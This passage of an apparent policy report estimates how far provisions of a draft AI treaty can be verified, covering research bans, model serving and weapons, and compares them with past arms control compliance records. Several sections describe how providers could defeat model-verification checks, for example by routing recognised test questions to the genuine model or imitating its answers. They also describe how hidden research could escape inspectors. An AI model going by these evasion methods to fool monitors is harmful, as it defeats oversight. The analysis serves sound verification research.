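Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He estimated how much computation each original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a hardware limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2 (2019).

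That level is around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in about 35 hours at full speed. Barnett estimates that the experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 11 hours on a single H100.

The draft lets a group own up to 16 H100s without registering them and train below 10²² FLOP without approval. A team could therefore develop many innovations of this kind without breaking the chip limit or the training cap, and only the research ban would prohibit the work. Scher knows of no detection method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world, though he did not study the question in detail.

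Barnett's figures could be too high or too low. He counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing. He also had no data from closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the researchers whose experiments he counted had plenty of chips and little reason to limit their use, and a team in hiding would use chips more sparingly. He also weighted all 36 innovations equally, though a few probably account for much of the progress.

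Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity required roughly doubled each year. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s. A hidden cluster of that size would draw about a megawatt, enough to raise the footprint score from 1 to 2. But these trends come from laboratories with rising budgets, and a ban might push researchers towards ideas that need fewer chips.

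### What makes research easier to detect

According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A secret team working in an office might therefore find a promising method without knowing whether it would work in a large model. Testing it would require a much larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

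The team might try to use a declared cluster for that last step. Inspectors could then review the code for large training runs and look for methods unknown before the treaty. These reviews would not stop a state that had a large hidden cluster as well as a small one. No one outside the laboratories knows how far a shortage of chips limits research, and published studies disagree.

The number of people who can do the work is also limited. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, though the count could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. Governments could track where many of these people work and interview them.

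However, interviews would produce many false leads. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 30,000 experts work on a secret project, and interviews flag 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. Interviewing everyone would flag 24 guilty people and about 1,500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be guilty. Any screening for a rare offence has this problem. Interviews are therefore more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for establishing a violation.

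Making the research a crime would discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Because this affects compliance but doesn't make the remaining research easier to detect, it belongs in the later adjustment of the base rate.

### The 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to gain confidence that parties are obeying a research ban, in four groups:

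| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Mostly in use for other purposes |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans | Audits and record-keeping have precedents, but automated review needs work |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Mostly needs substantial research |
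| Non-proliferation | 3 | Stopping the spread of secret methods and of models that can do AI research | Varies, and aims at prevention |

Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 measures are not verification in the usual sense. These are the three non-proliferation measures, public statements by leaders that secret projects are a serious offence, and education for researchers. All five might reduce cheating, but none provides evidence about whether a party has cheated.

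A long list of mechanisms does not justify a high score, because many of them depend on one another. Whistleblowers, interviews and signed statements from employees all require somebody inside to tell the truth. Some of the precedents are also weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice inspections of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are a reliable way to screen people.

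Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective against covert projects. For declared laboratories, he favours automated review, in which an AI system reads the code and experiment logs and reports only what is relevant to compliance. This could protect trade secrets better than human review would. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

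### When AI systems do the research

Automation could make a secret project much harder to find. Today a project needs both experts and chips. If AI systems could do the experts' work, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. The project would recruit fewer people, so fewer might reveal it. Copying a model also takes far less time than training a scientist, and small models can run on consumer hardware.

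Automating research at a declared laboratory could help inspectors. People develop ideas in conversation and on whiteboards, whereas an AI system working on a monitored cluster can leave a record of every instruction and result, which software could search for forbidden work. Reading everything an AI system writes also raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching a person all day.

The benefit depends on monitoring nearly all the relevant chips, because a state could do the forbidden research on a few undeclared ones. Timing also matters. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously contribute enough to AI research to be a major concern for inspectors. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. If capable models spread before then, a forecaster should lower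 the scores for covert projects and small groups.

### Scores for three kinds of violator

At a declared laboratory, a forbidden programme of any size leaves code, logs and chip use, so footprint scores 2. Distinguishability scores 1 because staff can present forbidden work as controlled research. It could reach 2 if auditors had full access to the code and the expertise to understand it. Access scores 2. The draft requires governments to open controlled research to review, but it mentions interviews and resident auditors only as things inspectors "could" use. Timeliness scores 2 because an auditor might stop a method before anyone tested it at scale. Readiness scores 2. The provision is self-reported, and better code review could move it to the inspected class.

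A covert state project scores worse. Footprint is 1 while the work stays small. Distinguishability is 0, because a government can disguise the project as legal work, such as medical AI, that uses the same people, chips and software. If inspectors came, the team would have up to 24 hours to remove incriminating files. Access is 2, as it is for other suspected sites. Timeliness is 0, because detection doesn't make a method any less useful to the state that has it. Readiness is 2, because intelligence agencies already do this kind of work, but the treaty would have to set up reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers. The provision counts as unchecked because it scores 0 on distinguishability.

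Small groups of academics or enthusiasts have no government to protect them. Police can get a warrant and seize their computers, and some groups would publish their results out of conviction. But a few people with ordinary equipment leave little trace, so footprint and distinguishability both score 1. Access also scores 1, because the treaty relies mainly on each government to police its own researchers and report what it finds, and its limit of 20 challenge inspections a year per country leaves few for such small groups. The provision narrowly qualifies as self-reported.

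A forecaster also has to decide whose conduct counts. If two students do banned research in a garage without the police knowing, the state has not materially violated the treaty, but the research has still happened. The forecaster therefore needs one estimate for violations by states and another for banned research by anyone.

### Four kinds of deployment rule

Harack and colleagues consider deployment harder to regulate than development, for four reasons. People use models in very different places and on different equipment. Checking how models are used exposes more private and military information. Even a small amount of use can do great harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. And in 2025, most methods for verifying a model's work were many times slower than the work itself.

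Since the draft treaty has very little on deployment, the scores here apply to four invented rules:

- **Public release:** no developer may offer the public a model that has not passed agreed tests. The developer must publish the results.
- **Internal use:** no company or government may use such a model for its own work. Each must report regularly on the models it uses.
- **Serving conditions:** declared data centres may run only approved models, with approved settings. Inspectors have continuing access.
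- **Weapons:** no AI-enabled weapon may fire without a human decision. Nobody has a right to inspect the weapons.

Some rules would fail under any of these arrangements. Harack and colleagues observe that a request to find flaws in software may come from its owner or from a criminal, and the computation could be identical. A rule that allows the owner's request and forbids the criminal's scores 0 on distinguishability unless inspectors can find out who is asking and why.

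### Public release, and the limits of testing

Outsiders can use a public model without the other side's help, much as satellites can photograph a missile silo. A release is visible to everyone, so footprint scores 3. Experts can question the model and compare its answers with the rule, so distinguishability scores 2. Access scores 1 because the rule requires nothing beyond published results. That puts the provision in the remotely observed class. Timeliness scores 2 if the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), timeliness scores 0 because nobody can recall the copies.

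Testing shows how a model behaved on one day with one set of settings. After the model passes, the operator could replace it, remove the filters on its answers, or let it compute for longer on each question. The operator could also train it a little further, which takes relatively little computation. If the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware could do the same.

An operator can even cheat during the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which is about customers who suspect they are not getting the model they paid for, describes three levels of opponent. The simplest opponent substitutes a cheaper model and ignores the checks. A more careful one recognises the test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The most capable tries to imitate the genuine model's answers to any question.

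*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that statistical tests become much weaker when a provider substitutes a different model on a random subset of requests. It concluded that customers had no software method that worked everywhere against a determined provider. A commercial provider cheats to save money, whereas a state might spend a great deal to pass a test. Repeating the tests at unpredictable times, with new questions and through ordinary customer accounts, would help, but it still wouldn't show which models the operator runs for itself.

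### Checking how data centres serve a model

Inspectors inside a data centre can try to prove that the model in use is the one that passed. Harack and colleagues propose that the operator submit an inference plan, which identifies the model by a digital fingerprint and states the hardware, the permitted topics and the limits on computation. The operator then records each exchange in a form that it can't later alter undetected, and inspectors check a random sample by re-running part of the computation, as they would for training. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network gateway with this kind of service in mind. The gateway would only preserve evidence, so others would have to judge whether the work was legal.

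Re-execution has to allow for outputs that vary between runs, because tiny rounding differences between chips add up. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 1,000 runs of a single prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with deliberate randomness switched off.

Their own method relies on the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who has the model, the prompt and the seed can predict nearly every token, and in their experiments more than 98% matched exactly. A provider who swaps or alters the model will usually produce more mismatches, or larger ones.

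The test used models that had been compressed to save money by storing each internal number in only four bits. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished compressed models from the originals almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect. When the provider and the verifier used different chips, a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers was difficult to separate from ordinary rounding noise. Checking also takes fairly little time, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. That weakens the objection about speed, at least where the verifier is allowed to hold a copy of the model.

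A government that refuses to hand over a copy of a model could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model. For one model with 13 billion parameters, generating such a proof took 803 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by having the provider commit to a record of the computation and reveal a few randomly chosen parts. Its guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because it relies on different models leaving statistically different records.

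Secure areas within the chips are another option. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes them as the strongest defence against a hidden substitution, if providers adopt them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in 2026 that existing versions did not yet work across several AI chips at once.

Random checks work much better for rules that are broken often than for rules that are broken rarely. If an operator uses an unapproved model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one answer from that model. But if a rule forbids helping anyone design a pathogen, and one exchange in a billion breaks it, a million random checks would have only a 0.1% chance of including that exchange. To enforce such a rule, software would have to screen every exchange, and users would try to disguise their requests.

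All these methods examine exchanges the operator has recorded. To show that a model never breaks a rule anywhere, inspectors would have to know about every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a few monitored places, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking a copy.

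For now, conditions on serving score much like the training cap on declared clusters. Footprint is 2, distinguishability is 1, and readiness is 1, which puts the rule in the self-reported class. Precision is 3 because checking a fingerprint gives a yes-or-no result. Harack and colleagues forecast a "yes" for data-centre rules after five years of effort, which would correspond to a move into the inspected class.

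### Use behind closed doors

A company can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that leading developers already did this, and argued that they might one day keep their best systems entirely for themselves. Automating AI research would be one of the most valuable internal uses, so a rule on internal use would cover some of the same conduct as a research ban.

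According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments and the public cannot reliably tell which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the safety procedures the company has announced. When a public product causes problems, customers complain and journalists report it, but an internal system produces no such signals.

Footprint scores 1 because the work runs on chips the company already owns. Distinguishability scores 0 because outsiders can't tell from reports alone whether a company is testing a new model or relying on it. Precision scores 1 because the rule would have to define when testing becomes use. The provision is unchecked, although an honest insider could still expose a violation. A network gateway would record the answers that staff receive from a data centre, but AI agents working for one another inside the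 data centre might send very little through the gateway.

### Weapons

Secrecy is a large part of why Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states have strong reasons to refuse inspection. They examine four things that a state might try to prove:

| Claim | Main difficulty |
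|---|---|
| The AI has no control over firing | Inspectors must see the design, and a remote computer could still send the order |
| The weapon has too little computing power to act alone | Inspectors must see the design |
| The weapon contains an approved model | The state can install different software after the inspection |
| The weapon was used lawfully | The records would reveal military operations |

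The third claim has the same weakness as a behavioural test, but worse, because armies update their software often. A weapon that passed in the morning could carry another model by the afternoon. Inspectors might later recover a fingerprint from battlefield wreckage, if engineers can build hardware that preserves one.

For the fourth, a weapon could log each decision and immediately send out a cryptographic commitment to the log. The state would reveal the log itself years later, when the secrets mattered less. This needs no speculative technology, and the prospect of exposure might deter some abuses, but the disclosure itself would come far too late to stop any.

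The weapons rule scores 0 on everything except precision and readiness, which score 1.

### Replacing conduct with things that inspectors can count

Negotiators can often raise a provision's score by regulating equipment or paperwork that the forbidden conduct requires, as the tanker rules did with ballast tanks. But the new rule may cover less than the old one.

Negotiators could make the research ban at declared laboratories easier to check by adding an equipment duty. Each laboratory could keep no more than eight H100-equivalents on its premises, all with listed serial numbers, and inspectors would count chips instead of interpreting code. Distinguishability and precision would each rise from 1 to 3, and the provision would move from self-reported to inspected. Yet by Barnett's count, eight chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied. Staff could also log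 in to chips elsewhere, so the treaty would need a matching duty on companies that rent out chips. A high compliance forecast for the equipment duty would therefore not mean that the research had probably stopped.

The rule on internal use could become a duty to register the fingerprint of every model stored in a declared data centre. Any unlisted model would be a breach, so inspectors would no longer have to decide whether a company was testing a model or using it. That would raise distinguishability from 0 to 2. Footprint would stay at 1, because a model is a set of files that an operator could encrypt or keep elsewhere. The provision would therefore move up only to self-reported.

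For weapons, a treaty could require a physical switch that breaks the firing circuit until a person closes it. An inspector could see whether the switch was there. The rule could reach the inspected class if states opened their weapons to inspection, but it would remain unchecked if they refused.

The table gives each score with its range in brackets, shown as a class that another careful scorer might reach. The scores assume today's tools unless otherwise noted in the row.

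| Provision | Footprint | Distinguishability | Precision | Access | Timeliness | Readiness | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip research | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | Inspected |
| Research ban, declared laboratories | 2 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | Self-reported (or inspected) |
| Research ban, covert state projects | 1 (1–2) | 0 (0–1) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | 0 (0–1) | 2 (1–3) | Unchecked (or self-reported) |
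| Research ban, small groups | 1 (0–1) | 1 (0–1) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (0–2) | 2 (1–3) | Self-reported (or unchecked) |
| Public release | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) | 1 (1) | 2 (0–2) | 3 (2–3) | Remotely observed (or self-reported) |
| Internal use | 1 (0–2) | 0 (0–1) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 0 (0–1) | 1 (1–2) | Unchecked (or self-reported) |
| Serving conditions, now | 2 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (3) | 1 (0–2) | 1 (1–2) | Self-reported (or inspected) |
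| Serving conditions, with tools | 2 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (3) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (3) | Inspected (or self-reported) |
| Weapons | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) | 1 (1–2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0–1) | 1 (0–1) | Unchecked |
| *Redrafted:* eight-chip limit for laboratories | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 3 (3) | Inspected |
| *Redrafted:* register of stored models | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | Self-reported (or inspected) |
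| *Redrafted:* firing switch, if states admit inspectors | 2 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) | Inspected (or self-reported) |

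## Building classes of past provisions and counting how often they were kept

Sorting AI provisions into classes helps a forecaster only if each class also contains older provisions whose outcome is known. Here are ten older provisions, sorted by the same rules as the AI ones:

| Past provision | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles (INF, 1987) | Inspected until 2001 | Missiles and their bases are large, and each side could visit the other's declared sites |
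| Missile and warhead limits (START I, 1991) | Inspected | Each side declared its weapons and let the other check them on site |
| Missile and warhead limits (New START, 2010) | Inspected until 2020 | Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads |
| Destruction of declared chemical weapons (1993) | Inspected | Inspectors can compare the stock with a list and watch its destruction |
| Freeze on missile launchers (SALT I, 1972) | Remotely observed | Satellites could count silos, and the text allowed no visits |
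| Limits on missile defences (Anti-Ballistic Missile, or ABM, Treaty, 1972) | Remotely observed | Satellites could see interceptor sites and large radars, and the text allowed no visits |
| Ban on nuclear tests except underground (1963) | Remotely observed | Distant sensors can detect an explosion |
| Whaling catch returns | Self-reported | Crews processed whales at sea, so the figures came mainly from the whaling nations |
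| Weight limits on warships (Washington, 1922) | Self-reported | Rivals relied largely on the weight that the owner declared |
| Ban on biological weapons (1972) | Unchecked | A weapons programme can look like ordinary biology, and reports are voluntary |

The table lists only the weight limits from the interwar naval agreements, because the limit on the number of battleships belongs in the remotely observed class. Someone classifying whole treaties rather than single provisions would probably call the agreements unchecked, because they set up no inspection body.

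The chemical weapons row covers only the stocks that governments declared. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, and the treaty's inspection agency verified the work. Russia finished in 2017. The wider ban has a much worse record. Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993. A government can destroy everything it declared and still keep undeclared weapons, just as an accurate chip register doesn't rule out a hidden cluster.

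A provision can also change class while it is in force. The INF treaty's inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it had only satellites and other intelligence to rely on. New START's limits took effect in February 2018. Two years later the governments paused inspections because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and never resumed them. Inspectors checked the limits for only about two of the eight years they applied.

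The end of those inspections gives some idea of what visits add. In a New START inspection, the host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the visitors chose one missile and counted its warheads. By 2024 the Americans had neither visits nor Russian data. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) still expressed high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits that year. The department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement rested on national technical means. Remote observation seems to have been enough here to rule out a material violation, and inspectors would mainly have helped detect smaller ones.

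### How the unit of counting changes the rate

A compliance rate depends on what counts as one case, as New START shows. The treaty was in force for fifteen years, from February 2011 to February 2026. It set three limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. For 2024, the U.S. State Department found Russia in breach of five other duties: admitting inspectors, attending meetings of the joint commission, sending notifications, updating its data twice a year, and discussing the exchange of data from missile tests.

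The table uses those eight duties, the American findings, and the assumption that Russia kept neglecting the five procedural duties until the treaty expired.

| Unit | One case is | Kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The whole treaty | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Party | One government's whole record | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Provision | One duty, kept by both governments | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Party-year | One government in one year | 26 of 30 | 87% |
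| Party-year, limits only | One government in one year since 2018 | 16 of 16 | 100% |

The last row treats the possible small excess in 2024 as too small to count. Counting it would give 15 of 16, or 94%. The provision row is also somewhat arbitrary. The treaty contains many more duties than these eight, and the State Department singled out five of the eight because Russia had broken them.

Counting agreements discards most of the information and leaves few cases. Counting provisions works poorly for large treaties, because one cheat among 186 parties is enough to mark a provision as broken. Counting parties avoids that problem, but the compliance rate then mostly reflects the many governments that were never tempted to cheat rather than the few that were.

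Counting party-years overstates the sample size, because Russia's four years of noncompliance came from one political dispute and are closer to one observation than to four. Treating the years as independent also gives the wrong answer for longer periods. At 26/30 a year, the chance of five compliant years in a row would be (26/30)⁵, or about 49%. But by the American account, both governments kept the treaty for its first eleven years before Russia stopped.

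Each case is one government's record under one provision over that provision's first five years, the unit that best fits the forecasts here. New START's limits, treated as one provision, therefore count as two cases, one for the United States and one for Russia, and both governments kept the limits.

### Whose judgement a compliance report expresses

Counting how often provisions were kept requires a source that judges compliance. For arms control, the most systematic public one is the US State Department's annual compliance report, whose April 2025 edition covers 2024. The Department prepares it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence and after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report is therefore the judgement of one government, which is a party to the treaties and a rival of several countries it assesses.

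In that edition, the U.S. State Department found that the United States had complied with all its obligations. Such a finding can depend heavily on legal interpretation, as New START shows. After Russia stopped providing data and notifications in 2023, the United States withheld much of its own data, stopped sending most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia claimed to have suspended the treaty, but the United States considered the suspension legally invalid. The State Department therefore classed Russia's conduct as a violation and the American response as a lawful countermeasure. A forecaster who checked only whether the data arrived would record a failure by both sides.

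The Department also separates violations from "compliance concerns", where it suspects a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. Under the biological weapons ban, it found Russia and North Korea in violation and had concerns about China and Iran. The distinction can be narrow. The Department believes that China, which joined the ban in 1984, had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, but it lists only a concern because it can't determine whether China has since eliminated the programme.

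Year-to-year comparisons can also mislead because the coverage changes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that the 2018 edition profiled only Russia under the biological weapons ban, while the next edition added other countries. A count of named countries would have shown a sudden rise in suspected cheating, but that rise may have reflected only a longer report.

The 2020 edition appeared while the Trump administration was leaving several arms control agreements, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized it for offering little proof. Some of the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't tell how strong it is. That year the American arms control envoy cited nine Russian compliance failures and said that New START was the only positive finding, according to The Washington Times (2020). A compliance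 rate can't be calculated from that count because nobody listed the obligations that Russia had kept.

The biological weapons ban has a known number of parties, 186 at the end of 2024. The Department found two in violation, so 184 of 186, or 99%, had no such finding. If the two concerns also count as violations, the rate is 98%. These rates are far too high to use for an AI forecast, because most of the 186 probably never wanted biological weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are a more useful group, because they could all have built large programmes. The Department found Russia in violation, raised concerns about China, and reported no violation by the other three. That gives a compliance rate of 4 of 5 if China complied and 3 of 5 if it did not.

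### Three Soviet promises from 1972

The Soviet Union signed SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the biological weapons ban all in 1972, so the three agreements come close to an ideal test of whether checking matters.

The Soviet Union kept the SALT I freeze on launchers, which American satellites could monitor. It also stayed within the ABM Treaty's limits on interceptors but broke a rule on where each side could put early-warning radars. The treaty allowed new ones only on a country's edge, facing outwards, but the Soviets built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the radar never went into service.

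Compliance with the biological weapons ban was far worse. According to the U.S. State Department, the Soviet Union became a party in 1975 but kept an offensive programme. The United States first reported the violation to Congress in 1984, and President Boris Yeltsin did not confirm the programme's existence until 1992, seventeen years after the ban took effect.

This pattern fits the idea that governments break the rules that others can't check. But the three promises also differed in how much they required. SALT I required the Soviet Union to give up little, whereas the biological weapons ban required it to give up an entire programme. The Soviet Union might also have broken a satellite-monitored rule that demanded as much. The radar also shows that a government will sometimes violate a treaty even when others can see the violation.

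### Reports that governments file about themselves

The self-reported class is harder to count because published figures usually measure whether a report arrived, which anyone can see, rather than whether it was true. Three such figures are available:

| Duty to report | Filed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Imports and exports under the Arms Trade Treaty | 46 parties, or 40% | 2025 |
| Voluntary returns under the biological weapons ban | More than 110 of 186, or about 60% | 2024 |
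| Data on armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European political agreement | About 53 of 57 states, or 93% | 2024 |

The first figure comes from ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026) and counts only complete reports. The share fell from 44% the year before. Only 26 parties gave enough detail for the study behind the article to call them significantly transparent. Germany did not report in full, but this is weak evidence that it was hiding illegal sales, since governments also miss deadlines because they lack staff or don't care much.

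The other two figures come from the U.S. State Department, which said Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan had failed to provide their Vienna Document data. Armenia cited its conflict with Azerbaijan, and Russia said it was responding to other countries that had stopped sharing data with it. Uzbekistan had sent nothing since 2003.

A government can also file a false report on time. Russia has consistently stated in its annual returns under the biological weapons ban that it had nothing new to declare in its biodefence research, and the US State Department calls these returns incomplete and misleading. China has filed every year since 1989 without mentioning its past programme. Both would count as compliant in a table of filing rates. In whaling, the classic case, Soviet fleets falsified their catch returns for decades, and the true figures came out only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists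 released them. There is no reliable count of how many other whaling nations reported honestly.

The interwar weight limits at least concern the conduct itself. Three of the Washington treaty's five parties, Japan, Italy and the United States, built ships well over the declared or permitted weight, so at most two of the five, or 40%, kept to the limits. That rate counts every overweight ship as a violation, though an excess of a tenth or a fifth on a few ships arguably didn't defeat the treaty's purpose.

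### Lippert's nineteen European agreements

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) studied nineteen agreements from 1919 to 2015 that limited conventional forces in Europe, a set large enough to compare agreements with and without monitoring. He scored how much authority governments had delegated to a body that managed each agreement, using nine items that included monitoring, on-site inspection, enforcement and the involvement of states outside the rivalry. He rated nine agreements successful (1), six somewhat successful (0.5) and four unsuccessful (0).

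The nine agreements whose managing body monitored the parties have a total success score of 7, a mean of 0.78. The other ten have a total of 5, a mean of 0.50. Part of this apparent support for monitoring comes from how Lippert defined the item. He gave the INF treaty and the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) no points for monitoring, because the parties inspected each other and the managing body didn't inspect them. For a forecaster who wants to know whether anyone was checking, both treaties belong in the monitored group. The means are then 8/11, or 0.73, for the monitored group and 4/8, or 0.50, for the rest.

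With so few agreements, either gap could be due to chance. A standard 95% interval for the first difference, 0.28, runs from about −0.10 to 0.65. The averages also depend on which cases are included. Lippert included two agreements that did not limit current rivals in the usual way, the 1954 Western European Union agreements and the 1998 Belfast Agreement on Northern Ireland. Both had monitoring and both succeeded. Without them, the monitored group's average in his original coding falls from 0.78 to 0.71 (5/7). He also grouped the peace treaties after each world war into a single case, and splitting them up would have changed the averages.

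Success is also very different from compliance, so a 0.78 from this table can't be used as a 78% chance of compliance. Lippert mainly scores agreements on whether the parties went to war over the matter covered and how long the agreement lasted. The 1920 treaty that barred fortifications on Svalbard counts as successful because its signatories never fought over the islands, although some fought each other elsewhere. He rates the 2008 ceasefire between Russia and Georgia as a full success, even though Georgia and the European Union accuse Russia of never withdrawing its troops as promised. Yet he gives the INF treaty only half a point, although it eliminated a whole category of missiles.

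Delegation as a whole also predicted success poorly. Lippert found that delegation scores accounted for only about 12% of the variation in outcomes (r² = 0.12). The Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine failed despite scoring 6.5 out of a possible 9 points, while the agreements on Svalbard, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits succeeded with one point each.

That one point was for the involvement of third states, which Lippert found to be strongly related to success, along with the involvement of international organisations. Agreements that involved third states average 0.89 in his table, and the others average 0.40. Splitting the nineteen agreements both ways, with his original coding of INF and CFE, gives these means:

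| | Third states involved | No third states |
|---|---|---|
| Managing body monitored | 0.83 (6 agreements) | 0.67 (3) |
| Managing body did not monitor | 1.00 (3) | 0.29 (7) |

Monitored agreements had better outcomes than unmonitored ones only where no third state took part. Where third states were involved, the unmonitored agreements did slightly better. Two of the four groups contain only three agreements, so this is weak evidence. Still, some of the apparent benefit of monitoring may come from third states that settle disputes and make it more embarrassing to leave. That is a reason to be cautious about a treaty between the United States and China alone, however good its inspections are.

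### What the nuclear record says about detection

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well nuclear verification systems had worked. He divided them into three groups and found no known major failure by the strongest system in any of them:

| Purpose | Strongest system | Weaker predecessors |
|---|---|---|
| Stop other states getting nuclear weapons | International inspections with wider access, under agreements called Additional Protocols | Inspections that focused on declared sites |
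| Limit American and Russian weapons | Mutual inspections under INF, START and New START | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Ban nuclear tests | A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations | Fewer sensors |

Baker counted a verification failure when the system missed a serious violation and a success when it caught one, but a compliance forecaster has to record a violation either way. Under the INF treaty, for example, the Americans detected the banned missile, but Russia had still developed it. Baker's review is therefore better evidence about detection than about how often governments keep their promises.

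Baker's review rests on very few cases, even as evidence about detection. It counts up to a few known attempts at serious violations, and the strongest systems detected all of them. If there were three attempts, and each had only a 37% chance of being detected, all three would still be caught about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Three detections out of three therefore can't rule out a fairly weak system. The review also can't include attempts that nobody noticed.

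The weaker predecessors did fail. Before the 1990s, international inspectors concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed others. Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Even so, each of these hidden programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Syria later built an undeclared reactor at al-Kibar. The building was destroyed in 2007, and inspectors afterwards found uranium particles there.

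Baker found no clear violation of the test bans, but in February 2026 a senior US State Department official accused Russia of violating a test ban and China of carrying out underground blasts despite a voluntary moratorium, according to The Washington Times (2026). Public evidence suggests the disputed tests were underground, so they don't count against the 1963 ban on testing elsewhere.

Baker also shows why the inspected class will stay small. He counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the CFE Treaty.

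### The rates for each class

The counts for the two best-checked classes are original to this report. They cover only the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), because these governments were parties to all the provisions and, as rivals, had a real reason to cheat. Each case is one government's record under one provision.

The inspected class has eight cases from four provisions: the INF ban, the START I limits, the New START limits and the destruction of declared chemical weapons. The remotely observed class also has eight cases from four provisions: the SALT I freeze, the ABM Treaty's limits on interceptors, its rule on radars and the 1963 test ban. In each class, one case ended in a known material violation by Moscow, after the provision's first five years.

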